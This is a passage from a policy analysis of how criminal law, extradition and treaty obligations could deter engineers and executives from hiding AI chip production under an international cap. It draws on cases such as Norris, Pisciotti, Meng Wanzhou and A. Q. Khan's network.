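The software administrator in the earlier examples would lose $300,000 by refusing to delete records, and faces an expected penalty of $400,000 for going along. That assumes a two-year sentence which the administrator actually serves. If courts suspended 86 percent of sentences, as they have under South Korea's accident law, the expected penalty would be

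0.14 × $400,000 ≈ $56,000

and the administrator would delete the records. In fact judges would only need to suspend more than one sentence in four to tip the decision. A suspended term still brings a criminal record and perhaps a lost job. If that were as bad as losing $500,000, the expected penalty would be about $99,000, which is still far too low.

Legislators can prevent suspended sentences by setting the minimum term above the longest sentence that judges may suspend. Japan and South Korea allow suspension for sentences of up to three years. South Korea's accident law has a one-year minimum, which left judges free to suspend almost every sentence. Taiwan allows suspension for sentences of up to two years, and its minimum for taking core technology is three years. Ko got a two-year sentence only by confessing.

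For the administrator, a three-year term with no chance of suspension raises the expected penalty to $600,000, twice the cost of refusing. But a judge may find a reason to acquit if three years seems too harsh for pressing a delete key on the boss's orders. If the chance of conviction fell from 50 percent to 25 percent, the expected penalty would drop to $300,000 and the administrator would have no reason to prefer either choice.

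## Could a foreign executive be extradited, or a state be obliged to prosecute?

If a fab's own government won't prosecute the people who hid its wafers, another government can charge them and request their extradition, the formal transfer of a suspect or convict from one country to another for trial or punishment. Extradition has put a few foreign executives in American prisons for cartel offences, but police arrested most of them outside their home countries. Requests to a suspect's own country fail more often, so a treaty might instead oblige that country to hold the trial itself.

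### From a charge to a prison cell

Prosecutors first charge the suspect, sometimes in secret so that the suspect keeps travelling. Their government then requests extradition from the country where the suspect is, usually under a treaty between the two countries. It can also ask Interpol to circulate a Red Notice, which allows police in some countries to hold a fugitive until the request arrives, as Crowell & Moring's *Exporting US Antitrust Law* explains.

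A judge in the country asked to extradite the suspect checks that the treaty covers the offence, but doesn't decide guilt. Most treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, typically one that carries at least a year in prison. The judge also considers exceptions, such as political offences or a risk of mistreatment. A minister normally makes the final decision, and the suspect can appeal. After extradition, the rule of speciality limits the trial to the offences for which the country extradited the suspect.

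Ian Norris went through nearly all of this. He had run Morgan Crucible, a British maker of carbon products, and American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices and then covering it up. They alleged that he and others wrote a script of false answers for colleagues to give investigators, and that when one subordinate couldn't keep to it in a rehearsal, the group separated him from the company. A British judge sent the case in June 2005 to the Home Secretary, who ordered extradition that September.

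The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, partly reversed the order in March 2008. Price fixing had become a crime in Britain only in 2003, and the alleged cartel had ended in 2000, so that charge failed the dual criminality test. Norris also argued that obstructing an American investigation wasn't a crime in England. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *House of Lords Hands Norris a Victory in Extradition Battle* (2008), the Lords asked whether obstructing a similar English investigation would have been a crime in England. It would have been, so the obstruction charges survived.

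Norris lost his last appeal against extradition in 2010 and was sent to Philadelphia. A jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice, and he received 18 months in prison and a $25,000 fine, which an appeals court upheld, according to Constantine Cannon's *Third Circuit Keeps Former Morgan Crucible CEO In Prison*. Under the rule of speciality, prosecutors could not try him for the cartel itself.

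A test engineer who falsified yields could end up in the same position. Suppose the United States made undeclared production a crime and South Korea didn't. A Korean court would probably refuse to extradite the engineer for making extra chips, but might agree to for lying about them, if Korean law punished the same lie told to Korean officials. Extradition could still fail if the engineer had lied to inspectors from an international body, because many countries' laws protect only their own officials. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court requires members to extend their laws against perjury and witness tampering to cases before that court. A chip treaty could do the same for false declarations.

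The law also has to exist before the offence. If a government agreed to a cap but took three years to pass its criminal law, staff who hid wafers in those years could argue, as Norris did, that their conduct was not a crime at the time.

### Arrested in transit

| Person | Nationality | Surrendered by | Wait between charge and arrival in the US | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Norris | British | Britain | About 6 years | 18 months |
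| Romano Pisciotti | Italian | Germany | 3 years and 7 months | 24 months |
| Maria Christina Ullings | Dutch | Italy | Almost 10 years | 14 months |
| Eun Soo Kim | South Korean | Germany | Nearly 5 years | 9 months |

Romano Pisciotti sold marine hose, the flexible pipe that carries oil between tankers and storage sites. An American grand jury charged him with rigging bids in a sealed indictment in August 2010. German police arrested him in June 2013 during a stopover on his flight home from Nigeria to Italy. Germany extradited him to the United States the following April, the first time American prosecutors had won an extradition in court on an antitrust charge, according to the Department of Justice's *First Ever Extradition on Antitrust Charge*. He pleaded guilty three weeks later and received a two-year sentence, which included the nine months and 16 days he had already spent in German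 custody, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Marine Hose Executive Who Was Extradited to United States Pleads Guilty* (2014). Uwe Bangert, a German charged in the same investigation, was still at large.

Germany's constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens to the United States. A Frankfurt court ruled that this protection didn't cover Pisciotti, an Italian, and that his conduct met the dual criminality test, according to McDermott's *CJEU to Rule on Extradition of EU Citizens in Criminal Antitrust Proceedings*. Pisciotti later sued Germany for discrimination. In April 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state may protect only its own citizens from extradition, as long as it first gives the suspect's home state a chance to claim him under a European arrest warrant. Italy had known about the case and done nothing, according to the court's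 *A Member State is not required to extend a prohibition* (2018).

That ruling gives EU governments a way to protect their citizens from extradition. If Italian police arrested an ASML manager on an American warrant, the Netherlands could ask Italy to hand the manager over to Dutch authorities first, provided they could prosecute under Dutch law.

Maria Christina Ullings, who ran cargo sales at the Dutch airline Martinair, avoided American prosecutors for almost ten years. The Netherlands has no prison term for price fixing, so an extradition request to the Dutch government would probably have failed. Italian police arrested her when she visited Sicily in July 2019. A court in Palermo approved her extradition and she dropped her appeal, according to the Department of Justice's *Extradited Former Air Cargo Executive Pleads Guilty*.

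Eun Soo Kim is the closest match to the people who would matter under a production cap. He was an account manager in South Korea for the German car-parts maker Continental. German police arrested him in Frankfurt in September 2019, and he eventually agreed to go to the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust Division Secures Conviction Against Extradited Foreign Executive* (2020).

These arrests depended on where the fugitive travelled. A vice-president who stays in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, would be much harder to arrest than one who regularly visits ASML in the Netherlands.

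### The countries that employ the suspects

The table shows what the United States could expect if it asked for a chip worker directly.

| Country | Extradition treaty with the US | Surrender of its own citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | None, though the two sides have an agreement on sharing evidence | Its law forbids it |
| South Korea | In force since 1999 | May refuse, but must then refer the case to its own prosecutors if asked |
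| Japan | In force since 1980 | May refuse |
| Netherlands | In force since 1983 | Allows it for trial if the person can serve any sentence at home |
| China | None | Its law forbids it |

Taiwan is the largest gap in extradition coverage, because it is home to TSMC. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, but some arrangements may still be possible. Britain signed a one-off agreement with Taiwan in 2013 over a British fugitive.

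Japan's extradition treaty with the United States does not guarantee that Japan will surrender a suspect. The treaty lists extraditable offences and also covers other crimes punishable by a year's imprisonment in both countries. The National Law Review concluded that Japan shouldn't be considered a safe haven and called suspects accused of obstruction "easy targets". Squire Patton Boggs (2020) was more doubtful, noting that the Tokyo High Court has broad discretion to refuse extradition, and thought it understandable that many indicted executives had stayed at home. When Barnes & Thornburg's *Extradition from Japan* appeared, Japan had never surrendered one of its citizens on an American antitrust charge.

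According to the blog Cartel Capers, a speaker on an extradition panel thought that Japanese cartel law might not cover price fixing on components, such as display panels that other companies build into phones. A production-cap law that applied only to finished AI processors could have a similar gap. If one country's law covered high-bandwidth memory and another's didn't, a manager at a memory company could be safe from extradition in the second country.

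The Takata airbag case is a better guide to what would happen to a yield engineer. Takata's staff sent carmakers false test data on airbag inflators, some of which later burst and killed people. The indictment quotes an email telling a junior engineer to "XX" bad results, the company's word for erasing them, according to Consumerist's *3 Takata Execs Face Criminal Charges Over Handling Of Deadly Airbag Defect* (2017). Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it compensation. American prosecutors also charged three former executives, Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi, who all lived in Japan, according to the Department of Justice's *Takata Airbag Inflator Matter* (2017).

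Officials said in January 2017 that they would work with Japan to extradite the three accused. More than six years later, the department's page *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)* still listed them as indicted, with no conviction or trial. It isn't public whether Washington made a formal request, so the case doesn't prove Japan refused one. But the accused had not been brought to court, even though the case involved falsified safety data and deaths, and the company had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a billion dollars.

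Other extradition requests have failed more openly. American prosecutors charged two former JPMorgan traders over the bank's "London Whale" losses of more than $6 billion in 2012. A Spanish court refused to extradite one, and officials judged that asking France for the other would be futile. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, partly because they had also lost faith in their main witness, according to KSL's *US seeks dismissal of charges in 'London Whale' case*.

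Suspects can also move to a country that has no extradition treaty with the one prosecuting them. Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, escaped from Japan in December 2019 while awaiting trial and went to Lebanon, which has no extradition treaty with Japan. NPR reported that the United States did surrender two of its own citizens to Japan for allegedly helping him. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in nearly every other country, which would leave suspects fewer countries to flee to. Members would still need extradition arrangements with each other, and the United States and China have none.

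### Why many executives surrendered anyway

Three other Takata executives flew to the United States and went to prison for fixing seatbelt prices. They agreed in 2013 to serve between 14 and 19 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Takata Corp. Executives Agree to Plead Guilty*. More than twenty Japanese employees of car-parts companies also went to the United States and served prison sentences. The two AU Optronics executives convicted by a San Francisco jury lived in a place that had no extradition treaty with the United States.

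A plea bargain is often the cheaper option for the accused. Norris's three colleagues gave up voluntarily and served four to six months, while he faced up to 41 months under the sentencing guidelines, as Jones Day's *United States Succeeds in Extraditing Foreign National Indicted for Antitrust Violations* (2010) noted. Take a person who would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison. Five months costs that person about $833,000, and the 18 months that Norris got costs $3 million. Surrender is then the better choice if the chance of eventual capture is above

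$833,000 ÷ $3 million ≈ 28 percent

That leaves out the limits on a fugitive's travel. A fugitive sales director can't visit customers in America or change planes in Frankfurt. If those limits are as bad as losing $500,000, the threshold drops to 11 percent.

Foreign suspects have other reasons to surrender to American prosecutors. Since 1996, prosecutors have been able to arrange for foreigners who cooperate to keep their right to enter the United States. An employer that wants a lenient settlement may also press its staff to settle. An indictment doesn't lapse while the suspect stays away, so a 45-year-old fugitive could lose decades of foreign travel.

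These pressures would work on the head of TSMC's American operations, who has to visit the company's Arizona plant. They would have much less effect on a software administrator who doesn't travel abroad for work or holidays. Young Bae Rha, who worked in sales in Samsung's memory division, also stayed away.

In three large American cartel investigations, into car parts, air cargo and displays, prosecutors charged 108 people and courts sent 53 of them, or 49 percent, to prison. Some of the 53 were Americans, and some of the others weren't fugitives (the display jury acquitted two), but half is still a reasonable guess at the share of accused foreigners a determined prosecutor could imprison. At the 49 percent rate, the software administrator's expected penalty would fall from $400,000 to about $196,000, which is less than the $300,000 cost of refusing to delete records. If the administrator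 could also expect to stay free for ten years, as Ullings did, the penalty would feel like about $76,000. The threat of a foreign trial therefore wouldn't be enough to deter the administrator without a realistic chance of a trial at home.

### Meng Wanzhou and the two Michaels

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, at the request of the United States. She was the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions.

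Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. In January 2019 a Chinese court retried a Canadian drug smuggler, Robert Schellenberg, and replaced his 15-year sentence with a death sentence. China also blocked imports from two large Canadian canola exporters. China denied that the detentions were retaliation, but few Western governments believed the denial.

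Meng's lawyers argued that her conduct wouldn't have been a crime in Canada, which had no comparable sanctions on Iran by then. In May 2020 the judge rejected this argument, holding that the essence of the charge was fraud, a crime in both countries, and that the American sanctions were part of the background that made the alleged lie dangerous to the bank. As with Norris, it was easier to extradite for the alleged deception than for breaking the business rule behind it.

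The case ended with a deal in September 2021. Meng accepted a statement of facts that said she had misled the bank, but formally pleaded not guilty, and American prosecutors agreed to postpone the prosecution and later drop the charges. She flew home that day, and within hours China released Kovrig and Spavor, whom it had held for 1,019 days.

Canada bore most of the consequences of an American prosecution. South Korea and Taiwan would be more exposed to retaliation than Canada was, because Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have fabs and staff in China. If police in Seoul arrested a visiting SMIC executive over undeclared wafers, the Korean government would have to consider the risk to Korean engineers in Xi'an and Wuxi. A government could reasonably decide that one conviction wasn't worth that risk, particularly if the extra chips had already been found and destroyed.

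Political discretion in the requesting country also weakens the threat. Ten days after Meng's arrest, President Trump said he would intervene in her case if it would help a trade deal with China. In August 2026 an American judge dismissed the bribery-related charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani at the Justice Department's request. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2026), the judge was satisfied that Adani's promise to invest in the United States hadn't influenced the department, but he said "irregularities" in its decision were concerning. Chipmakers have promised Washington far larger investments than most companies can offer, and their executives might hope for similar treatment.

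### What a treaty can make a government promise

Extradition would matter less if every government had to punish its own offenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, comes close to requiring this. Under Article VII, each member must:

- forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, and pass criminal laws to that effect
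- apply those laws to its own citizens wherever they are
- help other members with legal matters
- report the laws it has passed to the convention's inspecting body

The second duty would be especially useful for chips because it would let Taiwan's courts, for example, try a Taiwanese engineer for work done in a Chinese fab. But Article VII doesn't require a member to prosecute or surrender any particular suspect. And decades after the convention took effect, around a third of members still lacked laws that covered all the basic requirements. This would matter less under a production cap, since a few countries have nearly all the advanced fabs.

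Copying treaty language into criminal law can produce odd results. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob and car of a woman who was having a baby with Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014 because it didn't believe Congress had meant to treat a local assault as chemical warfare. A cap law would need a similar limit, perhaps a minimum number of hidden chips, so that mislabelling a box of samples doesn't become an international crime.

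The United Nations Security Council has imposed a duty of this kind on every country. It passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's secret trade in nuclear technology. The resolution requires all states to prohibit private individuals and groups from making, acquiring or trafficking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce those laws. They must also control exports of related materials, with "criminal or civil penalties" for violations. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds countries that never agreed to it. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a resolution, but if those two had already agreed on a cap, the main obstacle would be gone.

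Resolution 1540 still leaves a government free to do nothing about a particular person. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, with using front companies to evade sanctions on his sales to Iran's missile programme. The US government offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. China was bound by the resolution throughout, but nobody has brought him before an American court.

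Stronger treaties contain an "extradite or prosecute" clause, which requires a government that finds a suspect on its territory either to surrender the person or to send the case to its own prosecutors. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking has one, as do later treaties on torture and nuclear terrorism. The prosecutors must consider the case as they would any other serious crime, but they can decline to bring charges if the evidence is poor.

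The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, enforced such a clause against Senegal in 2012. Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad, had lived there since 1990, and Belgium wanted him tried for torture. The court ruled that Senegal had breached its duty and must prosecute him without further delay if it didn't extradite him. A special court in Senegal sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016. The clause worked, but only 26 years after he arrived, even though Senegal's government had no stake in the torture.

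A government that ordered the crime can misuse the option to prosecute at home. After American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Libya said it would handle the case itself, as the relevant treaty allowed. Britain and the United States didn't trust Libya to do so, and the Security Council kept sanctions on the country until it handed the men over for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands. An accused state could likewise try its own fab managers, acquit them, and claim it had met its obligations.

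The rules on counterfeit money, which are older than those on hijacking, may be a better model for chips. In 1929 a group of governments agreed to punish people who forged foreign banknotes as severely as those who forged domestic ones. Countries that wouldn't extradite their own citizens had to treat those citizens' forgery abroad as if it had happened at home. False output records are also a kind of forgery, and they harm the other members of a chip agreement more than the country where they originate.

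A treaty could also forbid prosecutors to favour a national champion. Under the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, economic interests and relations with other states must not influence investigations. Britain is a party, but in 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Britain's largest weapons maker, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. The House of Lords held that the decision was lawful. Other members criticised it in their regular reviews of each other's enforcement, but they couldn't reopen the case.

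None of these treaties could bind Taiwan in the normal way, because it isn't a member of the United Nations and can't join most treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, carries out its inspections there under agreements with the United States. A chip treaty would need a similar arrangement, and China would have to tolerate it.

### What happened to A. Q. Khan's suppliers

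Khan's network sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It is a good test because its members, like the people who might hide chip production, were engineers, traders and factory managers in several countries who made or moved specialised machinery. In October 2003 investigators seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and handed over its records.

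| Country | Accused | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A. Q. Khan, head of the network | None | Pardoned in 2004, house arrest until 2009 |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos, trader | Illegal exports to Pakistan | 12 months in prison, 8 of them suspended |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, engineer | Illegal exports and helping Libya's weapons programme | First trial collapsed, then 5½ years |
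| Switzerland | Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner, engineers | Breaking the law on war materials | 24 to 50 months, with no further time in prison |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, engineers | Breaking nuclear and weapons laws | 18 and 13 years, all suspended |
| Malaysia | B. S. A. Tahir, the network's main middleman | None | About 4 years' detention without trial |

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Many Pakistanis saw him as the father of their bomb. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly, and he died in 2021 without standing trial there. In 1983, a Dutch court had convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison for trying to obtain secrets from the Dutch enrichment industry, where he had once worked. An appeal court overturned that conviction because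 he hadn't properly received the summons.

Lerch's case shows that extradition can work between neighbouring countries. The Swiss arrested Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, in 2004 and extradited him to Germany the next year. His trial in Mannheim stopped in 2006, when the judges found that prosecutors had not given the court all the relevant files. A second court convicted him in 2008 after he confessed, and he gave up €3.5 million of his earnings.

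The Swiss case against the three Tinners nearly collapsed because they had been helping the CIA to expose the network. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed many of the files, which included designs for nuclear weapons, and refused to let prosecutors charge the three over their work for the Americans. They made a deal with prosecutors in 2012. Urs Tinner received a 50-month sentence, which he had already served by spending more than four years in custody before trial. Similarly, the best-placed informant in a fab might be working for a foreign intelligence service, and neither government would want to discuss that in court.

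South African police found eleven shipping containers of enrichment equipment at an engineering works near Johannesburg. Its owner, Johan Meyer, testified in exchange for immunity, and Wisser and Geiges then pleaded guilty. Neither man served his prison term, but Wisser spent three years under house arrest and forfeited several million dollars.

In Malaysia, Scomi Precision Engineering had made thousands of centrifuge parts in a new factory, where Urs Tinner supervised the work. Malaysian police accepted the company's explanation that it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and charged nobody there. Malaysia had no export law that clearly covered the parts until it passed one in 2010, partly because of Resolution 1540. The factory's machinists were in much the same position as technicians who process wafers without knowing they are undeclared.

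These results are poor for one of the most dangerous crimes of the period. Nobody in the table served a long prison term after conviction, and much of the punishment was detention before trial. Judges who were this lenient about centrifuges for Libya would probably not be harsher about processors that anyone may legally own. However, the network did most of its work before Resolution 1540, and several governments applied laws written for ordinary export offences. A cap that began with clear, matching criminal laws would avoid some of the worst gaps, though not the ones that Pakistan and the intelligence services created.

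### Crimes against humanity and AI chips

Scher and colleagues suggest extending crimes against humanity to researchers, which would, in principle, bypass governments that refuse to prosecute. The suggestion is one sentence in a note to *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website. It covers only researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth", and it doesn't mention chips.

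Existing law doesn't fit the researcher. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity is a listed act, such as murder or enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The accused must know about the attack and, for most crimes, must also have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A researcher who expects superintelligence to cure diseases, and who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, neither intends to kill people nor knows that people will die.

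Governments would therefore need a new crime based on risk. In 2021 a panel of lawyers drafted one for environmental campaigners, defining "ecocide" as unlawful or reckless acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe damage. A similar definition might cover someone who built superintelligence in breach of an international ban. But a court would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, and AI researchers' estimates of that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

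The International Criminal Court would also have trouble getting custody of suspects, because it has no police force. It has about 120 member states, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not the United States or China. An amendment that creates a new crime applies only to members that accept it. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors over cases involving Americans and Israelis. It is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its own engineers.

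Chip production fits even less well than research. A planner who releases 5,000 extra wafers is several steps from any disaster, because someone else has to buy the chips, gather thousands of them in one place and use them for a forbidden project. The court can convict a person for helping with someone else's crime, but generally only if they acted in order to make that crime easier. Most people who hid chips would instead do it for a bonus or to keep a job.

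Courts have occasionally convicted industrial suppliers of international crimes. Bruno Tesch was hanged in 1946 after a British military court convicted him of supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and Kurds. Dutch judges convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence in 2009 was sixteen and a half years. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because they couldn't establish that he knew about any genocidal plan.

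Both men supplied a substance whose use they knew about, and thousands of people had already died by the time they were tried. An AI chip can run a hospital's software as easily as a banned training project. A fab executive who knowingly sold hidden chips to such a project might be in van Anraat's position, but only if the project had caused mass deaths and a court still existed to hear the case. Until then, the executive's crime would be the false declaration, which a national court could try without having to predict whether the project would cause a global catastrophe.
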